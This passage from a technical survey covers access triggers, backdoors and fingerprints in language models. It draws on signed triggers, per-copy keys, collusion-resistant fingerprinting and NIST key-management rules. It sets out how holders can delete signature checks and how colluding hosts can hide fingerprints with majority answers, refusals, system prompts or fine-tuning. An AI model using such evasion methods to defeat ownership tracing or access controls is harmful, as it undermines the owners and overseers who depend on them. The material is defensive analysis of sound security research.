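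An owner who wants protection may not need to hide anything, and could put the signature in a separate field next to the prompt. The harder choice is how much text the signature should cover. If it covers only the latest question, an outsider could keep that question and change the earlier conversation to get a different answer. If it covers the whole conversation, the user needs a new signature for every turn. The choice is harder still for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a proposal for watermarking agents, cites their multi-step reasoning and use of tools as reasons the classifier design can't simply be reused.

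### Can training install a signature check?

SudoLM and similar systems learn their triggers from training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that an owner could train in a signature check the same way.

Kaneko considers backdoors that a model learns only from examples labelled as triggered or not. Any training procedure that installs a check for the trigger has learned it from those labels, so someone with the weights and an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the check. If the check is too hard to learn, training can't install it.

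Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Half of all lists satisfied each rule, so guessing would score 50%.

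| Rule | Score of the model with the backdoor | Score of someone reconstructing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the models memorised their training examples without learning the rule. They scored 82% to 87% on those examples but no better than chance on new lists.

The theorem doesn't rule out training a model to check signatures. It concerns recovering the check, and a signature scheme stays secure even when everyone knows how the check works. But verifying a real signature takes far more arithmetic than the rule these models failed to learn, and a model that learned to verify signatures only approximately might accept forgeries. An owner who wants guaranteed security against forgery has to build the check in directly, as Goldwasser and colleagues did.

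### Proving ownership without revealing the trigger

A publisher who reveals a fingerprint in a dispute can't safely use it again. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the publisher prove that it knows a trigger the suspect model responds to, without revealing the trigger. According to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), a system called ZKROWNN produces such proofs, each about 128 bytes long, and anyone can check one in under a second.

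Bogdanov and colleagues use a different kind of secret, a hidden pattern that barely changes the model's output when added to any input. Whoever trains the model creates this effect by choosing the random numbers in its first layer. To prove ownership, the trainer reveals the pattern, and a checker runs the model on two inputs to confirm the effect. In a test on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the hidden pattern produced an output of about $10^{-10}$, while the best pattern from three search methods produced 0.03.

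The same pattern works on every input, so once the trainer reveals it, anyone who sees it can use it. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, which would let the trainer prove ownership repeatedly without revealing the pattern. Their theorem applies to a restricted class of networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and it guarantees only that nobody else can forge the proof. It doesn't cover the case where someone copies the network and alters the first layer.

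Zero-knowledge proofs also can't help a publisher who can reach the suspect model only through a chat window, because the model's operator sees whatever the publisher types. A signed trigger works better in this case, because the operator learns that one trigger but can't make another.

### What a signed trigger still leaves exposed

Signed triggers prevent outsiders from making new triggers after seeing ones the owner has already issued, whether in request logs, system prompts that a model repeats, or queries shown in court. They don't protect against other kinds of leaks.

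An outsider who sees a valid input can resend it unchanged, which is called a replay. On a hosted model, the owner can include a one-time number and an expiry date in the signed message and have the server reject repeated or expired messages. These checks are unreliable on a distributed copy, because its holder can reset the clock and erase the record of past messages. If the signature covers one specific question, a replay gets only the answer to that question. A signature on only the words "medical access" would work as a fixed trigger, which the outsider could reuse with other questions.

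Anyone who steals the signing key can make as many triggers as they want. But the key is easier to protect than a shared password, because neither the model nor its users need a copy. If one signing server holds the key, it can leak only from that server or through the people who run it. After a theft, the owner of a hosted model can replace the verification key without retraining, but distributed copies will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key.

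If only the owner holds the key, users have to ask the owner for every signature. In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) propose this for models that run on customers' own machines. The customer sends the owner a short code computed from the input, and the owner returns a permission that works only for that input. The code can hide the input to protect the customer's privacy, but then the owner can't judge whether the input is acceptable.

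Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker who has the weights can easily find a plain signature check and delete it, recovering the original model without having to forge a signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can survive ordinary further training. Their method puts three copies of the network side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight slightly never changes the vote, so gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves the weights unchanged. But someone can still edit the network deliberately by keeping one copy and discarding the other two.

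Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to make the check harder to remove. Scrambling the model's code adds almost no overhead but comes with no guarantee. Secure hardware can protect the check if the customer's machine has it and the owner trusts the manufacturer. Running the whole model on encrypted data is provably secure but takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing. Cheng and colleagues also prove that indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough, though it isn't practical.

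For now, signed triggers are reliable mainly on hosted models. On those, ordinary server code could give the owner the same protection by checking the signature before the request reaches the model, and it would be easier to update.

**An authorised user who passes on answers.** A signature controls who can ask, but has no effect on what users do with the replies. They can forward an answer, submit questions for a friend, or collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries. For more realistic attackers, they show that the number of authorised answers $N$ has to stay below a limit of the form

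$$N<c\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures the complexity of the model, $\varepsilon$ is the error at which a copy would still be useful, $\delta$ is the chance that the attempt to copy fails, and $c$ is a constant. If a copy is useful only with half the error, the attacker needs about four times as many answers. The constant is unknown, so the formula doesn't tell an owner where to set the limit. A limit also does nothing about a single dangerous answer, which an authorised user can forward as soon as it arrives.

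## How much does a different key for each copy limit the damage?

An owner who distributes copies of a model can't prevent every leak, but can limit the damage by giving each copy its own key, since a leaked key should then open only that holder's copy. The reduction in damage can be very large or close to zero, depending mainly on what a thief can do with a single opened copy.

### A thousand copies

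Suppose an owner distributes 1,000 copies, and each holder independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the key in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

If each of 1,000 holders independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking their key in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, whether they share one key or have separate ones. With a shared key, any leak exposes all 1,000 copies, so the expected number of exposed copies is about 632. With separate keys, each leak exposes only one copy, so the expected number is 1,000 × 0.001, or 1, and the chance of three or more leaks in a year is about 8%.

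A separate key is also harder for a thief to use, because the thief must get hold of the one copy it fits, whereas a shared key works on any copy. This doesn't help against a holder who leaks on purpose, because that person has both the key and the matching copy.

The calculation assumes that holders leak independently, that no key opens another holder's copy, and that the harm from an opened copy is limited to that copy. The table shows how the expected number of exposed copies changes when one of these assumptions fails. If someone publishes an opened copy, all 1,000 copies are counted as exposed, because anyone can then download a working model.

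| Change to the example | Shared key | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 632 | 1 |
| Holders leak together in ten groups of 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% chance a year that the owner's list of keys leaks | 636 | 11 |
| Each leaked key has a 1% chance of opening any other given copy | 632 | 11 |
| 5% of leaks end with someone publishing an opened copy | 632 | 50 |
| Every leak ends with someone publishing an opened copy | 632 | 632 |

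Holders might leak together if they use the same contractor or the same insecure software. With separate keys, the average loss stays at one copy because each copy still has a 0.1% chance of exposure, but in a bad year 100 copies are now exposed at once. With a shared key, the average loss falls because there are only ten separate chances of a leak instead of 1,000. Separate keys then reduce the average loss by a factor of ten, rather than 632.

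The owner's key records can easily become the main risk. Someone who steals the full list can open every copy, and even a 1% annual chance of such a theft accounts for about ten of the eleven copies in that row.

Keys that open other holders' copies do similar damage. If each holder leaks with probability $p$, and a leaked key opens any other given copy with probability $r$, the expected number of exposed copies among $N$ is

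$$N\left[1-(1-p)(1-pr)^{N-1}\right]$$

When $r$ is 10%, this comes to about 96. This is a real concern with trained triggers, because a model that learns only the general style of its key, as happened with the fingerprint that Li and Kim tested, might accept other holders' keys.

How much separate keys limit the damage depends mostly on whether a thief publishes a copy that others can use. The thief can post an opened copy with its key, or retrain the copy so that it no longer needs one. If the locked material is dangerous knowledge, one published copy may do nearly as much harm as 1,000, in which case separate keys prevent almost none of it. They help much more when a copy is valuable mainly to its own holder, as with a model adapted to one hospital's equipment.

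### Several keys in one model

Giving each copy its own key is different from putting several keys in one model. El Feghali and colleagues want a single released file to serve both the public and authorised users, with different keys for different tiers of ability. This avoids the expense of running a separate version for each tier. It also limits a leak by subject, so that a stolen key for one tier opens that tier in every copy but leaves the others locked. (Retraining can undo this separation, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that good answers from one locked subject usually reopened the others.)

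An owner could also give each of 1,000 users a different key to the same file. If every key unlocks the same material, anyone who has the file can use any leaked key, and the expected loss returns to 632. Separate keys still help on a hosted model, where the owner can cancel one user's key without affecting the other 999.

Some locks can't easily have a different key for each copy. The lock by Wang, Ma and colleagues removes the weights that matter most, so every copy would lack the same weights and need the same key. If the owner instead removed a random 5% from each copy, two holders could recover most of their missing weights from each other's copies without any key, because on average only 0.25% of the weights would be missing from both. Either key would also restore the same original model, so the restored model wouldn't show whose copy it came from.

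### Does one user's key open another user's copy?

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) locks image classifiers using a written instruction, such as "with oil pastel", as the key. An image generator applies the instruction to 95% of the training pictures, which keep their correct labels. The other 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label. The trained model works properly only on pictures with the oil-pastel look, so an authorised user has to run each picture through the same generator with the same instruction. Averaged over five datasets, four models and two kinds of instruction, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from about 94% to 6%, and applying the key brought it back to 92%.

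Gao and colleagues say an owner could customise the instruction for each user, but they don't report building such copies or trying one user's instruction on another's copy. The closest evidence is an attack that used wrong instructions on a model that identifies cat and dog breeds. The model scored 15% on unedited pictures and 92% on pictures edited with the right instruction. It averaged 62.82% with wrong instructions, probably because different edits can change a picture in similar ways.

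Two users with different instructions might therefore unlock much of each other's copies. Wrong instructions did far worse, at 6.46%, when the owner had customised the generator with extra weights that the attacker didn't have. In that case, however, most of the protection comes from the secret generator, and users who shared it would still be separated only by their instructions.

Random strings offer a practically unlimited supply of keys, but they are poor substitutes for readable instructions. With "#9T8oN07y1%6$" as the key, one model still classified 58.60% of unedited pictures correctly. Editing a picture with this string hardly changes it, so the model has little basis for treating edited and unedited pictures differently.

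Ngo and colleagues tested separate copies more directly. They gave 100 simulated users a copy each and reused the 100 pictures from their watermark, but each user's secret key $sk_i$ determined a different set of false labels. For a picture $x$ and a classifier with $c$ categories, the label was

$$\text{label}_i(x)=\text{HMAC}(sk_i,x)\bmod c$$

where HMAC is a standard function that turns a key and a message into a number nobody can predict without the key.

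Each copy returned all 100 of its user's labels when given that user's key. Its answers matched other users' labels 10.04% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.10% on ImageNet, about what guessing would give with 10 and 1,000 categories. The highest match on CIFAR-10 was 23 labels out of 100, which is also about what chance would produce, because 100 users give 9,900 pairings of a copy with another user's labels.

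This shows that the labels can identify a copy, but Ngo and colleagues only compared sets of labels and did not try one user's key on another user's copy. The copy should reject that key, because each copy has its own verification key and checks signatures exactly. The same can't be assumed of a lock that a language model learns from examples, and there seems to be no published test of one holder's trained key on another holder's language model.

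The owner could run such a test simply by training several copies with different keys and trying every key on every copy. In the example of 1,000 copies, to lose fewer than one extra copy per leak, the owner needs a leaked key to open fewer than one in 1,000 of the others. It takes about 3,000 failed attempts to rule out a higher rate. Fifty-six copies would provide 3,080 pairings of a key with a wrong copy, although pairings that share a copy aren't fully independent.

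### Tracing a leak to its source

Separate keys also help an owner trace a leak. If a key appears on a public forum, the owner can look up who received it. A copy that a thief has retrained to work without a key is harder to trace, so the owner also needs to put different fingerprints in each copy. When a suspicious service appears, the owner sends it secret queries designed to reveal the fingerprints and checks whose appear in the answers.

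Giving each copy a different key works well against one careless or dishonest holder, but several holders can collude. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that runs its copies side by side and compares their answers to every incoming question. The copies should mostly agree on ordinary questions, but if only one contains a particular fingerprint, only that copy gives an odd answer to the secret query.

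The group can then hide the fingerprint by giving the answer that most of its copies produce, or by refusing to reply whenever the copies disagree. It could also give the least common answer, which is a poor choice against unique fingerprints but may work against other arrangements. The group doesn't need to know the secret queries in advance to do any of this.

### Fingerprinting codes

The standard defence is to give the copies some marks in common, so that colluders can't find every mark by looking for differences. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) explains the idea with a film sent to reviewers before release. The distributor assigns each reviewer a code and hides one symbol of it in each of several scenes. Reviewers who collude can assemble a new version from scenes in their own copies, but wherever all their copies contain the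 same symbol, the new version must contain it too.

A fingerprinting code is a set of codes chosen so that these unavoidable symbols identify a guilty reviewer, as long as the group is no larger than a certain size. It can't guarantee that the whole group will be identified, because the members can always release one person's copy unchanged. Cohen and colleagues use such codes to trace AI-generated text to the users who requested it, but the same reasoning applies to copies of a model.

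*DeepMarks* gave an early example for neural networks. Chen, Darvish Rohani and Koushanfar (2018), in *DeepMarks*, put a code into each copy's weights through a short round of extra training. In their illustration there are seven holders. Holder 6 has the code 1100110 and holder 7 has 1110001. If they average the weights of their copies, the owner reads a 1 only where both codes have a 1:

$$1100110\;\text{AND}\;1110001=1100000$$

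No other pair of holders would produce 1100000, so the owner can identify both colluders. This is more than Cohen and colleagues say a code can guarantee, because it assumes that all the colluders mix their copies.

In tests with 31 holders and small image classifiers, Chen and colleagues identified every colluder when up to five holders averaged their copies, and accused no innocent holders. With larger groups, they began to accuse innocent holders, and the share of colluders they identified eventually fell to 19.35%. Training the averaged model further didn't change the five-holder limit. However, the owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the code that identifies the holder.

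### Assigning fingerprints at random

Nasery and colleagues use a simpler code that the owner can check by sending queries. The owner creates $M$ fingerprints and, for each copy, randomly decides whether to include each one, with a probability of 0.243 in their experiment. To trace a suspect model, the owner sends it the query for every fingerprint. Each time the model gives the trained answer, every copy that contains that fingerprint gets one point. The copy with the most points is the likely source.

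Nasery and colleagues simulated 2,048 copies and groups of three colluders. With more than about 2,048 fingerprints in total, or roughly 500 in each copy, the owner almost always identified one of the three. This held whether the colluders gave their copies' majority answer, gave the minority answer, refused to answer whenever their copies disagreed, or used the best strategy the researchers could derive.

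The chance that all three colluders have a given fingerprint is $0.243^3$, or about 1.4%, so they have about 29 of the 2,048 fingerprints in common. Their copies agree on those 29 queries, so comparing answers doesn't warn the colluders about them. Each colluder's copy therefore gets at least 29 points. An innocent holder's copy contains each of those fingerprints with probability 0.243, so it gets about 7 points. The colluders can improve their odds a little by giving some other trained answers, which adds points to innocent copies, but not by enough to avoid being identified.

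The method requires a model to hold hundreds of fingerprints without performing worse. Nonsense queries do little harm to performance, but a dishonest host can filter them out. Natural English queries are harder to filter, but when the trained answers are random words, performance drops noticeably after about 256 fingerprints.

Nasery and colleagues avoid this by choosing answers that are unusual but sensible. They rank the possible next tokens, skip the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three. This let them put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a model with 1,024 fingerprints still recalled 77% of them, and one with 8,192 recalled over 60%.

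For $N$ copies, at most $K$ colluders and a failure probability of $\delta$, they prove that the owner needs no more than

$$M=O\!\left(2^{K}K^{K+1}\log(N/\delta)\right)$$

fingerprints, up to an unknown constant factor. The number of copies hardly matters. If $\delta$ is 1%, going from 1,000 copies to a million raises the bound by only 60%. The size of the group matters a great deal, because a fourth colluder multiplies the bound by about 25, and going from three colluders to five multiplies it by about 770.

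If the real requirement grew as fast as the bound, each copy would need about 6,500 fingerprints to guard against four colluders, which Llama 3.1 8B could hold. Guarding against five would take about 158,000, more than six times the largest number that Nasery and colleagues inserted. A better code might need fewer. In the text-tracing scheme by Cohen and colleagues, guarding against five colluders instead of three takes only about six times as much text, but tracing text is different enough that this is only a hint.

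Nasery and colleagues expect large groups of colluders to be rare because running $K$ copies for every question costs $K$ times as much. This argument is reasonable for a company that sells cheap access to a stolen model, but weaker for colluders who average their copies into one, because they pay for the extra copies only once. It doesn't apply to someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

The guarantee also assumes that a group whose copies all agree will pass on the shared answer. Nasery and colleagues leave collusion combined with fine-tuning to future work. If fine-tuning made each of three copies independently forget 23% of its fingerprints, the group would still have about 13 of the original 29 in common. That might be enough to identify one member, but *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* showed that a host who deliberately attacks the fingerprints can do much more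 damage.

Ordinary system prompts can also interfere with the fingerprint. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, tested it with system prompts such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and recall fell from 100% to below 10%. An optional training setting raised recall to about 90% but made the model less reliable at following system prompts. Although Russinovich and colleagues were comparing the fingerprint with their own method, a host can easily add a system prompt, so an owner should test for this before relying on the collusion results.

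### Sharing fingerprints between every pair of copies

Chain & Hash, Russinovich and colleagues' method, makes it hard to invent a fingerprint after the fact. The owner writes a set of questions, typically ten, and a list of 256 possible answers. The owner then combines each question with the whole set and runs the result through a standard hash function, which turns any text into an unpredictable number. That number determines which answer on the list goes with the question, so an owner can't choose answers that a rival's model already gives. If a suspect model gives at least two of the ten expected answers, the owner can claim it. Russinovich and colleagues estimate that an unrelated model would pass this test about once in 22,000 attempts.

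To deal with collusion, they make every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. Since $N$ copies form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, the total is at least

$$2\times\frac{N(N-1)}{2}=N(N-1)$$

For 100 copies, this requires 9,900 fingerprints, with 198 in each copy. For 2,048 copies, it requires about 4.2 million, with 4,094 in each. Random assignment needed about 2,048 in total and 500 in each.

One advantage of the pairwise design is that if two colluders give the trained answer to a fingerprint that only their copies contain, the owner can identify both. But three colluders who refuse to reply whenever their copies disagree would hide every fingerprint that only two of them have. For 100 copies, giving every group of three its own two fingerprints would take 323,400 fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues report no collusion experiment, so these figures follow from the design alone.

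Pairwise sharing also makes it hard to add customers later. Copy 101 has to share two fingerprints with each of the 100 copies already in use, but the owner can't add fingerprints to those copies. The owner would need to set a maximum number of copies at the start and give the early ones spare fingerprints to share with later ones. With random assignment, the owner can make each new copy without changing or checking the earlier ones.

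### The cost of many versions

Making one more version takes fairly little computing time, but the time adds up over many versions. Russinovich and colleagues timed the fingerprinting of each model on a machine with eight A100 processors. The quickest run, on the base version of Llama 3 8B, took about 8 minutes. The slowest, on the instruction-trained version, took 611 minutes, although another run with the same settings took 71.

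At 8 minutes per copy, one such machine could make 1,000 copies in under six days. At 402 minutes, the average for the slowest configuration, it would take about nine months. If the owner updated the model every month and replaced every copy, the slowest configuration would need about nine machines running all year.

Storage is a smaller problem. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 copies need 16 terabytes. The owner can save most of that space by storing the original model once and keeping only a small adapter for each holder. Chain & Hash also works when the fingerprints are in an adapter. The owner should merge the adapter into the weights before sending out a copy, because a holder who receives it separately can delete it.

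Adapters can also reduce the number of versions the owner has to train when customers buy different combinations of abilities. Ten optional abilities allow 1,024 combinations, and training a complete model for each would be wasteful. He et al. describe methods for training one adapter per ability and adding together the ones a customer needs. This saves training time, but two customers with the same combination would receive identical copies unless the owner also added individual fingerprints.

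Testing may take more work than training. The owner can test a file shared by all holders once, but separately trained copies may behave differently, so each needs at least a brief check that its key works, that other holders' keys don't, and that it still performs its ordinary tasks. *ModelLock* would be particularly laborious to personalise, because the owner would have to edit the training pictures again for each user, and the user would have to edit every picture submitted afterwards.

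An owner who hosts the model can avoid nearly all of this expense by using ordinary accounts.

### What tracing can deter

Tracing is useful mainly against holders who have something to lose. Cheng and colleagues propose that companies hosting a model put down a deposit and report every use of it. Testers then pose as ordinary customers and send secret fingerprint queries. If a company fails to report a fraction $\alpha$ of its public queries, the chance that $n$ tests catch it is

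$$1-(1-\alpha)^n$$

If a company hides 5% of its traffic, sixty tests would catch it about 95% of the time. A company that cares only about money should then follow the rules if the deposit times the chance of getting caught is larger than the profit from cheating.

Tracing a leaked copy requires querying it, which testers can't do if it runs on a private machine. Tracing also identifies a copy rather than a person, so if a hacker stole the copy from an honest customer, the fingerprints identify the customer. When several holders collude, the owner may identify only one of them.

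Cheng and colleagues call their fingerprint system "next-day security" because it detects violations after they happen. They say penalties can ensure that owners get paid, but preventing harmful outputs requires a check before the model answers. An owner can recover lost fees from a deposit, but identifying the leaker won't make people forget dangerous information they have already read.

If one published copy is enough to do the harm, giving each copy its own key helps mainly by making holders more careful. In the example of 1,000 copies, suppose the threat of tracing halves each holder's chance of leaking, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. The chance of at least one leak in a year then falls from 63% to 39%. To bring it down to 1%, tracing would have to cut each holder's chance of leaking about a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%.

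## Which rules for passwords and credentials carry over?

Many rules for handling keys go back to *La cryptographie militaire*, which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and learns how it works, so only the key has to remain secret. He also required that the correspondents be able to change the key whenever they wish, since otherwise one leaked key would ruin the whole system.

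Trained triggers often fail this test even before a leak. Li and Kim made working fingerprint queries using only the published method. Nasery and colleagues found that a dishonest host could defeat most fingerprints without knowing any of the secret queries. Owners also can't change the key in copies that other people hold.

The most detailed modern rules come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal agencies. The 2025 revision of its digital identity guidelines covers passwords in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*.

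### Choosing a key and checking all of it

The NIST rules require a password to have at least 15 characters if it is the user's only login check, or at least 8 if the user also needs something else, such as a code from a phone. Model owners can easily make a trigger just as hard to guess, since even ten random tokens have far too many possible combinations for an attacker to try.

NIST also requires systems to reject any new password that appears on a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones. This rule carries over, but an owner should also reject keys that share a long fragment with a published trigger. NIST tells systems to compare the whole password with the list, not parts of it. The sample key in the SudoLM paper would have passed that check, because it is only the opening of a longer string that Wang and colleagues had already published.

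A system must also check the entire password, with only small allowances for typing mistakes, such as ignoring a space at the end. This rule is harder to apply to a trained trigger. An ordinary login program checks the whole password automatically, but a model may respond to only part of its trigger, as some models did in tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues. On a hosted model, the simplest remedy is to have ordinary code check for the exact trigger before the request reaches the model.

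NIST also forbids password hints that someone can read without logging in. False activations can act as hints, because they show an outsider that a guess is getting close.

### Limiting guesses

The system must disable the password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account. NIST chose this number as a compromise between stopping attackers and avoiding lockouts of honest users. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

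The owner of a hosted model can count requests, but counting failed attempts to use the trigger is harder. A login form has a field for the password, so the system can detect a wrong one. A wrong trigger is odd text within a prompt, and the model responds as it would to any other prompt. To count failures, the owner would have to give the trigger its own field, and then the server could check it instead of leaving that to the model.

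A per-account guess limit also gives less protection when all users share one trigger, because an attacker can use every account to guess the same string. At 100 guesses per account, someone with 1,000 accounts would get 100,000 guesses. That is still far too few to find a trigger of ten random tokens, but it gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance of finding one made of two common words, if there are 400 million possible phrases.

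Even 100 attempts are too many if false activations are common. At the 0.7% rate that Li and Kim measured for empty prompts, the chance of seeing a fingerprint's secret answer at least once in 100 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.007)^{100}\approx 50\%$$

Nobody can limit how many triggers the holder of a distributed copy tries. This is closest to the theft of a password file, which a thief can attack without contacting the server. An earlier edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* warned that attackers could make many billions of guesses per second this way, so passwords would have to be orders of magnitude more complex to resist them. Guessing a trigger is much slower because each guess requires running the model, and a random ten-token key would be safe from guessing even at password speeds. But unlimited attempts also let the holder search for near misses and test any candidate triggers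 recovered from the weights.

### Storing the key

A well-designed login system doesn't store passwords. It puts each password $p$ through a hash function $H$, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and stores only the result:

$$h=H(\text{salt},p)$$

The salt is a random value that the system stores next to $h$, so two users with the same password get different results. When someone logs in, the system repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who copies the file still has to guess each password, and the function is deliberately slow to limit how fast the thief can guess. NIST requires salted hashing and recommends a further step that uses a secret key stored separately, preferably in protected hardware. Without that key, the thief can't test guesses against the stolen file.

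A trained trigger can't be protected by hashing the way a stored password can. The training examples have to contain the trigger itself, and the model may memorise it. If the trigger were hashed before training, the hash would become the string that activates the model.

Designs that move the check out of the learned part of the model do better. A model with a built-in signature check contains only the public verification key, so reading the model doesn't help anyone forge a signature. The private tokenizer designed by Shaaban and Elmahallawy probably has to list each key in readable form, because it recognises the key as a vocabulary entry. The server could instead hash whatever the user enters as a key, compare the result with a stored hash, and pass the special token to the model if they match.

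If the server adds an ordinary trained trigger after a user logs in, it can store users' passwords as hashes, but it still needs a readable copy of the trigger.

### When to change the key

NIST's advice on when to change a secret appears to conflict. NIST says systems must not make users change passwords on a schedule, only when there is evidence of compromise. But its *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020) limits how long cryptographic keys should be used. It recommends using a shared authentication key to protect new data for no more than two years, and a private signing key for at most one to three years.

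When people have to change their passwords, they often make small, predictable changes, while a computer can generate a new random key. A good trigger is also random, so the advice on cryptographic keys fits it better than the advice on passwords.

In a draft revision of *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker (2025) explain that the suggested key lifetimes depend more on how well an organisation controls access to its keys than on the strength of the cryptography. An unauthorised person is more likely to get hold of a key in two years than in one, and the same is true of a trigger that 200 people share. Changing the key regularly also limits the damage from leaks nobody notices. If a leak is equally likely at any time, changing the key once a year ends the thief's access after six months on average.

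However, NIST warns that changing keys often can increase risk when people distribute them by hand, because people make mistakes. It also accepts that the cost of replacing keys can be "painfully high", especially when many people in different places hold them. In those cases, it may be better to spend more on protecting a key and keep it longer.

A shared trigger that hundreds of users type is therefore poorly suited to frequent changes. Scheduled changes make more sense for a safety trigger, because no user has it.

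An organisation should revoke a compromised key and stop using it to protect anything new. NIST also requires a written recovery plan that lists all the keys, the people to notify and the method for issuing replacements. The owner of a hosted model can follow all of these rules, and should also record which versions respond to each trigger.

Evidence from before the leak can remain useful. If a recipient has held a signed message since day 1 and the signing key leaks on day 15, the recipient may still have reason to trust the message, according to NIST's guidance. The same reasoning applies to a fingerprint check done before a leak.

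Organisations are often slow to deal with exposed credentials. In *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Meli, McNiece and Reaves tracked secrets that developers had accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only about 19% were gone after roughly two weeks. Deleting a key from a web page doesn't cancel it, so this figure doesn't show how many still worked.

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* reports that 70% of the valid credentials GitGuardian found in public GitHub repositories in 2022 still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from making the problem look serious, and its figure covers only credentials that those tools could find and test. Still, most of these credentials should have been much easier to cancel than a trained trigger, so model owners can't assume that they would replace a leaked trigger promptly.

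### Detecting a stolen key with decoys

An owner can't respond to a leak without knowing about it. According to NIST's guidance on keys, "the worst form of key compromise is one that is not detected."

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes a way to detect that a password file has been stolen. For each account, the system stores the hashes of several passwords, perhaps 20. One is the real password, and the rest are decoys called honeywords. A separate server stores the position of the real password in each list, but none of the passwords.

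A thief who steals the file and works out all 20 passwords still has to choose one to log in with. If the decoys are convincing enough that the thief can only choose at random among $k$ passwords, the chance of choosing a decoy is

$$1-\frac{1}{k}=1-\frac{1}{20}=95\%$$

When someone enters a decoy, the separate server raises an alarm.

The owner of a hosted model could use decoy triggers in a similar way without training them into the model. The owner would place random strings in old logs, configuration files and other places where a thief might look for the real one, and the server would raise an alarm if a request contained a decoy. False alarms would be rare because an honest user is extremely unlikely to type a random ten-token string. If each place held a different decoy, the alarm would also show where the leak happened.

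Decoys wouldn't work everywhere. SudoLM's training data pairs the real key with full answers to restricted questions, so a thief who saw the data could easily tell the key from a decoy paired with refusals. A thief who got the real key from an authorised user would never need to try a decoy. Someone who knew the decoys could also enter them to cause false alarms, so an alarm should start an investigation rather than automatically lock everyone out.

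Decoys are much less useful when people have their own copies of the model. If a thief steals a password file and picks a decoy, the owner finds out because the thief has to log in to test it. Someone with a copy of the model can try all 20 candidates on their own machine without the owner knowing.

The owner could train the model to give plausible but false answers to decoy triggers, so that a thief might use a decoy without noticing. Any false answers the thief published might also reveal where the leak came from. But false answers could be dangerous, and each extra trigger might interfere with the others or activate by accident. There seems to be no published test of this idea.

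### A different password for each device

The closest legal parallel to a separate key for each copy comes from consumer electronics. Manufacturers used to ship many routers, cameras and other connected devices with the same password, such as "admin". The IoT Security Foundation's *Consumer IoT Security Guidance* explains that compromising one such device compromises every device with the same password.

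The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023, in force since April 2024, require a device's password to be unique to that device or chosen by the user. The European standards organisation ETSI has a similar requirement in its standard EN 303 645. The UK regulations also bar manufacturers from using simple sequences such as "password1" and "password2", or deriving passwords from public information.

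They can derive a password from a serial number if they use a suitable encryption method or a keyed hash. A model owner could use the same approach to give copy $i$ the key

$$k_i=\text{HMAC}(K,i)$$

where $K$ is a master secret that only the owner knows. The owner could then calculate any copy's key when needed instead of keeping a list of them all. But anyone who stole $K$ could do the same, so it would need at least as much protection as the list. It is also much smaller than a list and easier to keep inside secure hardware.

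Even keys generated this way wouldn't keep trained copies separate if a model also accepted keys meant for other copies.

The UK regulations apply to certain consumer devices and exclude cryptographic keys and the keys that programs use to access online services. They are a useful comparison for companies that distribute model weights, but they don't impose a general legal duty to give every copy its own trigger.

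Other parts of the standard are harder to apply. A technical specification that closely matches it (ETSI, 2024) requires a simple way for the user or an administrator to change a device's password. Changing a trained trigger requires retraining the model, and an owner who wants to keep knowledge locked has good reason not to let the model's holder retrain it. The specification also requires protection against repeated guessing over a network, but this doesn't help when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

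The parallel with device passwords is weakest when the owner of a model wants to keep secrets from the people who hold copies of it. A device password mainly protects the device's holder from strangers, so both the manufacturer and the holder want it to work. A key in a distributed model may instead protect the owner's secrets from the holder. ETSI's *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) is meant to protect against elementary attacks and does not focus on attackers with sustained physical access, according to its introduction. Everyone who holds a copy of a model has the equivalent of that access.

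### Who checks the key

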